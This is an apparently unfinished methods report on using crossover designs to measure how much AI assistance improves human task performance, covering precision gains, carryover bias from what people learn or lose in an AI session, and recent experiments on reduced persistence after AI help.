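# Crossover and within-subject designs in AI assistance experiments, and the problem of carried-over knowledge

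## What is a crossover experiment, and how much precision does it add?

In a crossover experiment, each participant works under two or more conditions in random order. The design is most familiar from medicine, where a patient might take one asthma drug for a month and a different one the next, but researchers also use it in agriculture, education and website testing. It seems well suited to research on AI assistance because the same person can do one task with an AI system and a similar task without it, and the difference between the two scores shows what the AI contributed. Such a study can need a quarter as many people as an ordinary trial. But participants who use the AI first may learn something from it and carry that knowledge into the session without it.

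Researchers usually call experiments on AI assistance human uplift studies. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines these as studies that measure how AI affects human performance relative to a status quo, typically through a randomised controlled trial (an experiment in which chance decides who gets what). Uplift is the change in a person's task performance caused by access to AI, compared with a stated alternative. The same uplift is a different finding when the alternative is a search engine than when it is no tool at all. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, safety researchers often compare people who have AI tools with people who have only basic internet access. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also described control groups with access to human experts or other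 software.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes that performance goes up, when AI access may also leave it unchanged or lower it. That complaint seems fair, but the word is in common use. In this report, uplift can be positive, zero or negative.

### Two ways to compare AI with no AI

In a parallel-group trial, researchers randomly assign each person to only one condition, then subtract the unaided group's average score from the AI group's. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most common design in its field and notes that drawing a causal conclusion from it can be quite straightforward. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, but it does so less reliably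 when the groups are small. With twenty people in each group, chance can easily put more of the able people in one group, and the resulting difference in scores looks just like an effect of the treatment.

A within-subject design measures the same person under more than one condition, and a crossover is a within-subject design that randomizes the order of the conditions. The simplest crossover has two periods, each consisting of one session with one condition and one measurement. Half the participants follow the AI-first sequence, with AI in the first session and no AI in the second. The other half follow the unaided-first sequence, which reverses that order. Each participant serves as their own control, so their general skill at the task affects both measurements and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

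*Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with ten participants and two treatments, A and B. On average, the five people who took A first scored 9.6 points higher on A than on B, and the five who took B first scored 7.8 points higher on A. The average of these differences, 8.7, is the estimated effect of A compared with B. Scores also fell by about 0.9 points from the first period to the second, which increased A's lead when A came first and reduced it when A came second, so averaging the two sequences cancels the effect of the drop.

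That slip is a period effect, a change between sessions that is the same whatever the condition, such as the effect of general practice or fatigue. Carryover is the effect of what happened in an earlier period on performance in a later one. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a page from an online statistics course, explains that carryover does not bias the comparison if both conditions leave the same amount behind, because it then behaves like a period effect. Bias comes from differential carryover, the difference between what an AI session and an unaided session leave behind for the next period. A two-period crossover cannot separate this difference from the uplift it is meant to estimate.

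Standard precautions include a washout period, which is a gap between periods meant to let the effects of the first one fade, and counterbalancing, which means arranging the orders, and often the tasks, so that each condition appears equally often in each position. With two conditions, it is enough to assign half the people to each sequence. Researchers can also fall back on the first-period comparison, which compares the two randomised groups using only the first session, when nothing has carried over yet. This leaves half the data unused and turns the study into an ordinary parallel-group trial.

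### When the design fits the treatment

According to Dworkin and colleagues, a crossover suits a clinical trial when the patient's complaint stays stable for the length of the trial, the treatment starts working fairly promptly, and its effect disappears soon after the patient stops taking it. Chronic pain often meets these conditions, but most acute pain goes away on its own, leaving nothing for the second treatment to relieve.

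A treatment that cures people violates the last condition. Penn State's *Crossover Designs* points out that if treatment A cures the patient in the first period, the effect of treatment B can't be observed in the second. Vaccines pose the same problem. Li and colleagues give them as an example of a treatment that permanently alters the course of a condition, which means a person doesn't start the second period in the same state as the first.

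Crossover designs fail for teaching for the same reason, and teaching is much closer to AI assistance. Penn State uses educational tests as an example, because what people learn in the first period may change them permanently. The lasting change can also be a habit. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, discuss an HIV-prevention trial in which young women aged 16 to 21 used a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill in random order. Once the ring is in place, it takes no effort for a month. A participant who has grown used to that may find a daily pill especially burdensome and take it less faithfully than if she had started with it. Shi and Ye call this behavioural carryover. Because it works through habit rather than through any drug left in the body, waiting for the drug to clear would not reliably remove it.

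AI assistance takes effect quickly, since help arrives with the first answer. A novice's skill is not very stable, because people improve with practice, but that is tolerable as long as they improve equally in both sequences. The third condition, that the effect ends when the treatment does, is harder to meet, because people keep whatever they understood from the AI's answers after the researcher closes the window. An AI that simply did the work would have a temporary effect, like an asthma inhaler, but most current systems also explain some of the work, which can teach the user as a lesson would.

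### The case for measuring the same people twice

*The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025), an economics paper, argues that experimenters should not use parallel-group trials by default. It gives three advantages of within-subject designs. They remove much of the variation between people from the comparison, so a parallel-group trial sometimes needs four to eight times as many subjects to reach acceptable statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). Second sessions are cheap because the researcher has already paid to recruit participants and train staff. Finally, the data contain a treatment effect for each individual as well as an average.

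List illustrates this last advantage with his earlier experiment, in which men and women approached the same sports-card dealers to buy the same kinds of item. Across six dealers, women were quoted an average of $1.67 more than men if he counts only each dealer's first quote, and $10 more if he counts both quotes. Three dealers quoted women more, two quoted both sexes the same price, and one quoted women less. A parallel-group trial could not have shown this pattern because it would have had only one quote per dealer.

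A within-subject design needs three assumptions that a parallel-group trial does not. List calls them balanced panel (nobody drops out between sessions), temporal stability (scores do not depend on when the researcher takes them) and causal transience (outcomes are not affected by carryover from earlier treatments or anticipation of later ones). Randomizing the order of treatments largely addresses temporal stability, because the analyst can then estimate and remove a period effect. List regards causal transience as typically the hardest of the three to satisfy.

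An experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy shows how a within-subject comparison can fail. Participants judged a car salesman who lied about a car's condition. The lie cost the buyer $250 in repairs in one scenario and $1,000 in the other. Among people who read only the $250 scenario, 36 percent called that lie very unfair, compared with 18 percent of those who read both. Reading both scenarios changed people's judgement, and adding more participants would not have removed that effect.

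List is most enthusiastic about what he calls stealth designs, in which people do not notice that their treatment changes from one moment to the next. The card dealers, for example, haggled with hundreds of customers a day and had no reason to remember any one of them. He advises "great care" with all other designs. An AI experiment can hardly be stealthy, because participants notice when the chatbot disappears. The four-to-eightfold saving is real, but AI researchers are claiming it in the kind of study where List is least sure they should.

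### How much precision the second session buys

To illustrate the saving, suppose forty novices diagnose faults in a small computer network, and an examiner scores each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Without AI they average 40 points. The true uplift is 15 points, so with AI they average 55. Scores within each condition have a standard deviation, σ, of 20 points. The within-person correlation, ρ, is 0.5. It measures how closely one person's scores in two sessions agree after the analyst removes condition and period effects. If ρ were 1, the first score would predict the second perfectly, and if it were 0, the first score would be no help in predicting the second. The example assumes for now that nothing carries over between sessions.

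We compare designs by the variance of the estimated uplift. Its square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true uplift. N is the total number of people.

In a parallel-group trial each group has N/2 people, so the average of one group has variance σ²/(N/2), or 2σ²/N. The estimate is the difference between two independent averages, and their variances add:

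Parallel-group trial: 4σ²/N

With σ = 20 and N = 40, this comes to 40, and the standard error is 6.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly plus or minus 13 points, and the trial would detect a true uplift of 15 points at the 5 percent significance level only about 64 percent of the time.

A researcher can improve on this without giving anybody both conditions. Everyone takes an unaided pretest, and only then does the researcher randomise them to AI or no AI. The analyst uses the pretest to predict each person's later score and compares the groups on what is left over, a method called analysis of covariance. A pretest that correlates ρ with the outcome explains a share ρ² of its variance, which leaves 1 − ρ²:

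Parallel-group trial adjusted for a pretest: about 4σ²(1 − ρ²)/N

In the example this is 30, which gives a standard error of 5.5. The figure is approximate because the analyst estimates the prediction from the same data, which slightly reduces precision. The gain depends on regressing on the pretest rather than just subtracting it. Subtraction adds the pretest's own noise, which exactly cancels the benefit at ρ = 0.5.

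Guo and Deng (2015), in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, report that Microsoft's analysts cut the variance of queries per user, a search measure, by 40 to 50 percent by adjusting for users' pre-experiment behaviour. In *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025), the same kind of adjustment reduced the required sample for an HIV trial by up to a third. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring baseline task performance before randomisation and adjusting for it in the analysis.

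In a crossover, the analyst starts from each person's own difference, the AI score minus the unaided score. Each score has variance σ², and because the two share whatever is stable about the person, the difference has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over N people divides this by N:

Two-period crossover: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

In the example, the crossover estimate has a variance of 10, so its standard error is 3.2 points. With 40 people, the study detects the 15-point uplift more than 99 percent of the time. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about AI. At that threshold, the crossover detects the uplift about 95 percent of the time, against about 29 percent for the unadjusted parallel-group trial. The parallel-group trial would need 160 people to match the crossover's precision.

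A period effect does not change this result if the analyst averages within each sequence first. If practice adds 5 points to everyone's second session, the AI-first group shows a difference of 10 and the unaided-first group a difference of 20, so the midpoint is still 15. Shi and Ye prove the general version, and they warn against pooling all the individual differences when a trial deliberately assigns unequal numbers of people to the sequences. With 24 people in the AI-first sequence and 16 in the other, pooling would give 14 instead of 15.

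One of List's advantages needs a qualification, because finding out who benefits from AI takes several measurements per person in each condition. In the example, every participant has the same uplift, but the differences between their scores with and without AI have a standard deviation of 20 points, entirely because of noise between sessions. If the scores follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of the participants would score worse with AI than without it. A researcher who took those scores at face value would wrongly report that AI harms a sizeable minority of novices.

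### When one score says little about the next

A crossover needs fewer people for two reasons. It collects two scores from each person, which halves the number needed, and it removes the stable differences between people, which multiplies that number by 1 − ρ. Shi and Ye show that a crossover therefore needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as an unadjusted parallel-group trial. List's range of four to eight times corresponds to a ρ between 0.5 and 0.75. The table gives the standard errors for the 40 novices at other values of ρ, and the number of people each parallel-group trial would need to match the crossover.

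| ρ | Parallel: standard error | Pretest-adjusted: standard error | Crossover: standard error | People to match, parallel | People to match, pretest-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 3.7 | about 114 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 160 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 400 | 144 |

When ρ is near zero, the pretest adds almost no precision, and the crossover's only advantage is that it needs half as many people. Forty people measured twice are then as informative as eighty people measured once. When ρ is high, the pretest also adds precision, which comparisons with the plain parallel-group trial tend to hide. As the last column shows, a trial adjusted for the pretest needs 2(1 + ρ) times as many people as a crossover, which is never more than four times as many.

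Researchers can easily assume too high a value of ρ. In a crossover, ρ is the correlation between an aided score and an unaided one, which could well be lower than the correlation between two unaided scores. If the AI does most of the work, an aided score reflects the AI more than the person. Tasks that draw on different skills would also lower ρ, as would inconsistent marking or a group of novices who all know equally little. AI may also narrow or widen the spread of scores, whereas the simple formulas use the same σ for both conditions. A pilot study with a few dozen people can give rough estimates of ρ and the spread in each condition, and is worth running before choosing a sample size.

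Researchers can also lose the added precision by ignoring, in their analysis, that each person received both treatments. Li and colleagues examined 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments and found that 60 presented their results as if separate groups of patients had received each treatment. Only 19 reported a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval that took the pairing into account. In the network example, treating the 80 scores as if they came from 80 different people would amount to setting ρ to zero, and would give a standard error of 4.5 instead of the correct 3.2.

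### What it costs

A crossover takes more of each novice's time because everyone attends two sessions, which matters little if a session lasts an hour but a lot if the task takes several days. It still needs only 80 sessions in total, compared with 160 for the equally precise parallel-group trial. The pretest-adjusted trial needs 120 people, and therefore 240 sessions if the pretest is as long as the main task. A shorter pretest would take less time but would probably be less predictive. Whether people or hours are scarcer varies from study to study, but people are usually scarcer when a team wants trained biologists or security professionals.

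The other drawback is dropout. When someone leaves after the first session, the study loses that session's score too, because there is no second score to compare it with. Missing data are common. Of the 83 glaucoma trials, 62 had some, and 52 of those excluded the patients with incomplete outcomes. If 8 of the 40 novices failed to return, the crossover's standard error would rise only from 3.2 to 3.5.

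Who leaves matters more, because the estimate describes only the people who stay. If the weakest novices give up after a discouraging first session without AI, the comparison within each remaining person is still fair, but the estimate will be too low if AI helps weak novices most. List suggests giving participants most of their payment at the end.

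## How does carryover distort the estimate of AI uplift?

The standard error of 3.2 points for the forty novices is based on the assumption that nothing carries over from the first session to the second. If something does, the crossover estimate can be biased, and recruiting more people reduces its random error without removing the bias. The size of the bias depends on the differential carryover.

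### A model for one score

Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, sets out the standard model, in which each score is a sum:

score = person effect + period effect + uplift (if the person has AI) + carryover + random noise

The person effect is a person's general ability at the task. The uplift, τ (tau), is 15 points in the network example. Carryover is zero in the first session. In the second session, it is λ_A (lambda) for people who had AI in the first session and λ_U for people who worked unaided.

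Let m be the average person effect, which randomisation makes the same in both groups apart from luck, and let π₁ and π₂ be the two period effects. The model then predicts these four averages:

| Sequence | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | m + π₁ + τ | m + π₂ + λ_A |
| Unaided-first | m + π₁ | m + π₂ + τ + λ_U |

The analyst subtracts the unaided average from the AI average in each row:

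AI-first: τ − (π₂ − π₁) − λ_A

Unaided-first: τ + (π₂ − π₁) + λ_U

Averaging the two rows cancels the period effects, just as it did when practice added 5 points to everyone's second session. The carryovers remain:

Expected crossover estimate: τ − (λ_A − λ_U)/2

The two carryovers have opposite signs because what people keep from an AI session raises their later unaided score, which the analyst subtracts, while what they keep from an unaided session raises their later AI score. The error is only half the differential carryover because carryover affects only the second session. The expected difference between the AI and unaided groups is τ in the first session and τ − (λ_A − λ_U) in the second, and the crossover estimate is the average of the two.

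### Three cases

The table gives the averages for the novices under three pairs of carryovers. It leaves out any period effect, since that would cancel anyway.

| Carryover | AI-first group: AI, then unaided | Unaided-first group: unaided, then AI | AI minus unaided in each group | Crossover estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_A = 8, λ_U = 2 | 55, then 48 | 40, then 57 | 7 and 17 | 12 |
| λ_A = −6, λ_U = 2 | 55, then 34 | 40, then 57 | 21 and 17 | 19 |
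| λ_A = 5, λ_U = 5 | 55, then 45 | 40, then 60 | 10 and 20 | 15 |

In the first case, the AI explains how to trace a fault, and people remember some of the explanation. They also learn from working alone, but less. The AI-first group therefore does better without AI in the second session than it otherwise would have, which lowers the estimated uplift from its true value of 15 to 12.

In the second case, people who start with AI get little practice, and perhaps they grow used to the help and try less hard once it is gone. They score 34 unaided, when they would have scored 40 without a first session. That low score makes the AI look better than it is, and the estimate is 19.

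In the third case both sessions leave 5 points behind. This acts just like a period effect, so the estimate is correct.

Retained knowledge makes the estimate of uplift too low, while lost effort or practice makes it too high. The estimate can be too high even if AI makes no one worse, because the bias depends on how much people learn in one session compared with the other. If an hour of working alone raised people's later scores by 10 points and an hour with AI raised them by 2, the estimate would again be 19.

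Suppose the true uplift is 15 points and participants keep all of it, so that an AI session raises their next score by 15 points more than an unaided session would. The estimate would be 7.5 points, half the true uplift. It could be even lower if participants spend the AI session reading explanations that only help them later.

That possibility also matters when the true uplift is zero. Koner describes a 1986 argument by Andrew Willan and Joseph Pater that a treatment with no effect should leave no psychological carryover. This is reasonable for a drug compared with a placebo, but it seems wrong for AI, which could leave today's score unchanged while teaching the user something, or while doing the part of the work that would have taught them. With zero uplift and the carryovers of the second case, the expected estimate is 4 points. A study of forty people would then produce a statistically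 significant result about a quarter of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

### How much bias is too much?

A small study might sensibly accept some carryover, because a biased estimate can still have a smaller typical error than an unbiased one. In the first case, the crossover is off by 3 points on average and has a standard error of 3.2, which gives a typical error of about 4.4 points (the square root of the squared bias plus the variance). The unadjusted parallel-group trial with forty people has no carryover bias, but its typical error is 6.3 points, or 5.5 after adjusting for a pretest.

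With 400 people the comparison reverses, and the parallel-group trial has the smaller typical error. The crossover's standard error shrinks to 1 point, but its bias stays at 3, so its typical error is 3.2 points. The parallel-group trial's is 2.0, or 1.7 with the pretest. The crossover's 95 percent confidence interval contains the true uplift about 84 percent of the time with 40 people, but only about 15 percent of the time with 400.

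Some researchers only want to know whether there is any uplift. Shi and Ye show that carryover that hides an effect doesn't increase false positives in a one-sided test, but makes real effects harder to detect. Under their simplifying assumptions, the crossover still detects effects more often than a parallel-group trial of the same size if carryover hides less than 41 percent of the effect when ρ is 0.3, 50 percent when ρ is 0.5, or 61 percent when ρ is 0.7. For the forty novices, the limit is 7.5 hidden points, which corresponds to a differential carryover of 15.

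An underestimate is cautious when researchers want to show that an AI system helps, but risky when they want to show that it helps too little to be dangerous. Shi and Ye's result about false positives is not reassuring in the second case, because the serious mistake there is to miss uplift that exists.

### Other explanations for the same four averages

Suppose a research team has the averages from the first case but doesn't know what produced them. The AI-first group scored 55 with AI and then 48 without it, while the unaided-first group scored 40 without AI and then 57 with it. The gap between AI and no AI was 15 points in the first session and 9 in the second. Differential carryover of 6 points would explain the drop, but two quite different explanations fit the numbers equally well.

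A ceiling on the score can reduce the uplift in the second session even when carryover is equal. Perhaps any first session, with or without AI, teaches people enough to raise the unaided average by 8 points, from 40 to 48. The AI-assisted average rises only from 55 to 57, because the remaining marks are for faults that neither the novices nor the AI can diagnose from the information provided. The uplift itself therefore falls from 15 points to 9 as people gain experience. Statisticians call this a treatment-by-period interaction, meaning that the treatment's effect differs between sessions.

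The other explanation is luck. If the AI-first group happened to be 3 points better at the task, practice added 5 points for everyone, and the true uplift was 12 points in both sessions, the four averages would again be 55, 48, 40 and 57. A 3-point gap in ability would not be unusual, because with twenty people in each group and half the variation in scores due to stable differences between people, the standard error of that gap is about 4.5 points.

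The crossover estimate is 12 under all three accounts, but it is wrong only under the first. Under the ceiling account, it is the correct average of two uplifts, 15 and 9. Under the luck account, 12 is the true uplift, and the first-period estimate of 15 is too high.

More analysis of the same four averages can't show which of the three accounts is correct. Koner explains that four averages allow only three independent comparisons. One is used for the uplift and one for the period effect, which leaves a single number for everything else. *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison* (2025), a paper that uses a crossover trial as a model for studies of siblings, gives two equivalent ways to calculate that number. The analyst can subtract the second session's gap from the first's (15 − 9) or compare the two groups' totals (103 and 97). Both methods give 6, which any of the three accounts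 could produce.

*CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), the reporting guideline for crossover trials, notes that people sometimes use "carry over" and "treatment by period interaction" interchangeably for this reason. It also reports an argument by the statistician Stephen Senn and others that using the estimated carryover to correct the treatment effect has little value. In the example, half of 6 is 3, and adding 3 to the crossover estimate gives 15, which is the first-period comparison. The correction produces the first-period comparison whatever the data, so the analyst loses the crossover's extra precision and is left with that of a parallel-group trial.

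The HIV-prevention trial that Shi and Ye analysed shows the same ambiguity. Among participants who started with the ring, 55.6 percent used it consistently, and 44.4 percent later used the pill consistently. Among those who started with the pill, 48.0 percent used it consistently, and 52.8 percent later used the ring consistently. The ring's advantage was 7.6 percentage points in the first period and 8.4 in the second. Shi and Ye say that the ring may really have had a larger effect in the second period, that the ease of using the ring may have made people worse at taking pills afterwards, or both. They judge that carryover is unlikely to have altered the result much because the gap between these advantages is so small. That is reasonable, but in a trial of 247 people the observed gap could be small by chance even if the true gap is larger.

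### The assumption in terms of potential outcomes

The problem doesn't depend on the additive model. Ho and Min (2025) describe the same problem using potential outcomes in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*. Each person has a score they would get under each possible history, and the researcher sees only the score for the history the person actually had.

By the second session, a participant can have one of four histories: AI then unaided, unaided then AI, AI both times, or unaided both times. A two-sequence crossover produces scores for only the first two. Ho and Min add a hypothetical score, the one a person would get if they joined the study at the second session. They define carryover as the person's actual second-session score minus this hypothetical one. In the first case above, a novice scores 48 after an AI session but would have scored 40 if they had joined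 late, so the carryover is 8.

Ho and Min prove that the second session gives the true uplift under three conditions, in addition to the usual ones for an experiment. The first is that average carryover is the same in both directions. The second is that the people working with AI in the second session are comparable with those working without it, after adjustment for relevant measured variables. The third, which they call parallel trends, is that any drift in scores between sessions is the same with AI as without it, which a score ceiling would violate.

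Randomising the order does not guarantee any of these conditions. Ho and Min's example for the second condition is a trial of the diabetes drug Ozempic. People who take it first may start exercising more and continue after they stop taking it, which would make them no longer comparable with the other group. Their example for the third is a hypothetical problem-solving prompt that helps in the first session and also changes how participants approach later problems. A good AI explanation might have a similar effect.

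The second condition overlaps with the first more than it appears to in Ho and Min's list. Because session order was randomized, any lasting change caused by the first session, including new exercise habits, can count as carryover, which the bias formula covers. But if some people drop out because of how their first session went, the remaining groups may differ in ways that no value of λ describes.

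Ho and Min also invent an extreme case, an opioid painkiller called Moxycontin. It relieves back pain, but withdrawal is so severe that patients who take it first are in far more pain during their placebo period. The regulator concludes that the drug causes back pain. The rule is reversed here, because the first treatment harms people afterwards, which should make the drug look better relative to placebo, not worse.

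The withdrawal pain raises the placebo scores, which makes the drug's scores look low by comparison. The trial would therefore exaggerate the relief, just as the second case exaggerated the uplift from AI. The direction of this bias is easy to get backwards, so it helps to fill in the four averages before predicting it.

### Adding carryover to a real survey

Ho and Min do not recommend these designs for estimating an average effect unless practical constraints require them. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, a working paper from Peking University, derive essentially the same bias formula but conditionally endorse the designs. They ask researchers to explain why they expect roughly equal carryover and to report how large a difference would overturn the result.

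To show what unequal carryover does, they added some to a survey experiment by Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston. In the survey, 453 people answered two questions in random order, on a three-point scale, about whether the government should spend more or less. One question called the spending "welfare" and the other called it "assistance to the poor". People supported less spending when it was called "welfare". The difference was −0.289 points (standard error 0.070) using only each person's first answer, and −0.278 (standard error 0.033) using both. Including the second answer therefore roughly halved the standard error and barely changed the estimate.

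Liu and Zhang then subtracted 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had seen "welfare" first, as if the word had also made them less favorable to the poor. This doesn't change the first answers or the estimate based on them. By the bias formula, the pooled estimate moves by half of 0.20, to about −0.18, and loses more than a third of the effect. Its standard error remains 0.033, because subtracting the same amount from everyone in a group doesn't change the spread. The pooled confidence interval would run from about −0.24 to −0.11, which excludes the original estimate, and its width would not reveal the bias. The usual statistical test for carryover did not detect the change either.

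They base their endorsement on how large carryover tends to be in practice. Across eight political science and public administration papers with significant pooled effects, the estimated carryover gap averaged 35 percent of the pooled effect, ignoring its direction, which corresponds to a bias of about 18 percent. The effects would have lost statistical significance only if the gap had averaged 117 percent. For the forty novices, whose estimated uplift was 15 points, carryover from an unaided session would have to exceed carryover from an AI session by about 18 points before the uplift stopped being significant.

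This is decent evidence that carryover rarely reverses the sign of an effect in surveys. It is weaker support for using crossovers to measure AI uplift, where the size of the effect usually matters as well as its sign. Carryover could also be much larger in uplift experiments, because participants may learn far more from an hour of working through a problem with an AI system than from a survey question that takes a few seconds to answer and isn't meant to teach them anything.

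### Which effect does the study need?

So far the true uplift has meant the effect of AI on someone new to the task. A study could instead estimate the effect of AI in the second session, either on people who have already used it or on people who have already practised without it. Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, define a separate effect for each history. They show that a crossover with only two sequences provides no unbiased estimate of either effect, or of carryover, without further assumptions.

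The first-period comparison is the right one for estimating AI's effect on newcomers, however much participants learn afterwards. It assumes that scores do not depend on treatments still to come, which Jiang and Ding call no anticipation. Participants who know they will get AI next time may put less effort into an unaided first session, and those who know they will lose it may take careful notes. Researchers can reduce this risk by not announcing the order in advance.

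Measuring how much AI helps someone who has already practised requires comparing second-session scores with and without AI among people who all worked unaided in the first session. The crossover includes a group that then switched to AI, but no group that stayed unaided. If carryover explains the averages in the first case, a group that stayed unaided would score 42 in the second session, and AI would still add 15 points. If the ceiling explains them, that group would score 48, and AI would add only 9.

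Another way to measure uplift is to compare having AI all along with never having it, which is how Shi and Ye define the treatment effect in the second period. This comparison is arguably the closest to ordinary use, since people who have an AI system tend to keep it, and what they learn from it is part of its benefit. Under the carryover account, people with AI in both sessions would score 63 points and people who never had it would score 42, an uplift of 21. Under the ceiling account, the scores would be 57 and 48, an uplift of 9. The crossover estimate is 12 under both accounts, so it could be well below the effect of continued access or somewhat above it.

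A teacher might instead want to know which order works better. Ho and Min treat the effect of sequence as a legitimate question, and give the example of teaching children New Math before or after a standard curriculum. Carryover is part of the answer to that question, so there is no reason to remove it.

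## What do people carry out of an AI-assisted session?

The bias formula depends on λ_A, which is what an AI session adds to a person's next unaided score, and λ_U, which is what an unaided session adds to their next AI-assisted score. The values for the forty novices are invented. Several recent experiments give evidence about the real size of λ_A, but their results differ even on whether it is positive or negative. One reason is that people take several things away from an AI session, some of which help them later and some of which hinder them.

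### Five kinds of carryover

The simplest thing a participant can carry over is an answer. A novice who watches the AI trace a fault to a mistyped address will do well if the next task contains the same fault, even without understanding the fault. Remembered answers raise λ_A, which makes the crossover estimate of uplift too low, but only if the two tasks overlap.

Knowledge and methods carry over to more tasks. If the AI explains how to find a fault by testing one link at a time, the novice can do the same on a network they have never seen. This also raises λ_A and lowers the estimate. If the AI taught a wrong method, λ_A falls and the estimate rises.

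People also get better at using the AI. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, reports that fluency with AI tools behaved like a separate skill that seniority did not reliably predict. This skill causes no bias in a two-period crossover, because the group that uses the AI first does not use it again. In a longer sequence where participants return to the AI, it would raise their later AI scores and make the uplift look larger than it is for a newcomer.

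Missed practice is easy to mistake for a negative carryover effect. If the AI does all the work, the novice may start the second session exactly as they started the first, which would make λ_A zero. The estimate of the AI's benefit is still too high if the people who worked alone first learned something that helps them once they have the AI.

Lower effort can make λ_A negative. Someone who has been getting answers in seconds may find the unaided task tedious and give up on problems that a newcomer would have solved, which makes the AI look more useful than it is.

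People come out of an unaided first session with practice, familiarity with the format and perhaps some tiredness. An AI session has some of the same effects, and these shared effects cancel out when the two orders are compared. People get experience of making mistakes and recovering from them mainly by working alone. Whether that experience helps in a later AI session depends on how they use the AI. A novice who remembers where they got stuck can ask a better question, but the memory is of little use to one who pastes in the whole problem.

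### Fractions and reading after GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about a short session. It reports three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 354 adults to solve twelve fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. Everyone then solved the same three test problems without the assistant. The researchers had given the assistant every practice problem with its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Pay did not depend on performance, and anyone could skip a problem.

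The AI group solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 74 percent for the control group. The standardised difference, or d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores), was −0.45, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.22. The AI group skipped 20 percent of the problems, compared with 11 percent for the control group.

Liu and colleagues point out a serious flaw in this comparison. To leave only people who could do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but a person with the AI could pass that check by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 control participants but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. The exclusions removed many of the weakest control participants but few of the weakest in the AI group, which would produce a gap on the test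 even if using the AI had no lasting effect.

Liu and colleagues corrected this in their second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and people who solved none of them or failed an attention check were excluded, which removed 11.7 percent of the AI group and 12.9 percent of the control group. In case the sudden change of screen had put people off, the researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared before the test, just as the AI did. The AI group solved 71 percent of the test problems and the control group 77 percent (d = −0.20, with an interval from −0.36 to −0.03). Skip rates were 10 and 7 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The loss was less than half as large as in the first experiment. Chance may explain some of that drop, but the faulty exclusion rule is probably the main reason,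 and the second experiment deserves more weight.

The third experiment used reading passages from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. After one pretest question, 201 people answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three more without it. On those last three, the AI group got 76 percent right and skipped 8 percent, while the control group got 89 percent right and skipped 1 percent (d = −0.42 for correct answers). Five practice questions probably do little for an adult's reading, so missing that practice should barely lower scores. A loss this large looks more like the result of lower effort than of missed practice, although the interval for d runs from −0.73 to −0.11, so the true loss could be small.

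In all three experiments, the gap in skipping is about half the gap in solving (9 of 17 percentage points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13). Since a skipped problem counted as wrong, giving up outright explains at most about half of the loss. The rest comes from wrong answers, which could reflect a lack of practice or half-hearted attempts.

Two details of the fraction experiments helped the control group, and an uplift study might not share them. First, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution. People without the AI made most of the mistakes, so they saw most of the solutions and got a short lesson as well as practice. Second, one of the three test problems had also been a practice problem. People who had worked it out themselves probably remembered it better than people who had copied the answer, so remembered answers can favour the unaided group.

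### Did asking for answers cause the loss?

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who said they mainly got answers from it later solved 65 percent of the test problems and skipped 13 percent. The 27 percent who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, much like the control group. These self-reports don't establish that copying answers caused the worse results or that hints are harmless.

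But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed to begin with. The remaining 37 people said they had not used the assistant at all, and chat logs mostly confirmed it. They had worked alone, like the control group, yet they solved 89 percent of the test problems and the control group solved 77 percent. The AI is unlikely to have caused that difference, so these people were probably more able or more determined. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems and would not reveal much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is not necessarily causal.

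*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, has a similar limitation. Participants worked unaided, then with optional AI help, then unaided again. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone, but people who were already struggling may have been more likely to request it.

Motivation can also fall without an obvious loss of performance. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues) reports four experiments with 3,562 people on everyday writing tasks such as emails and performance reviews. Fortune (2025) reported that some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then worked alone, while others worked alone both times. The AI improved the first piece of work but gave no lasting advantage on the second. People who had lost access to it reported 11 percent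 less intrinsic motivation and 20 percent more boredom. Boredom alone is therefore weak evidence that λ_A is negative, and a study that pays for good work may prevent some of the damage.

### Losses when people are learning something new

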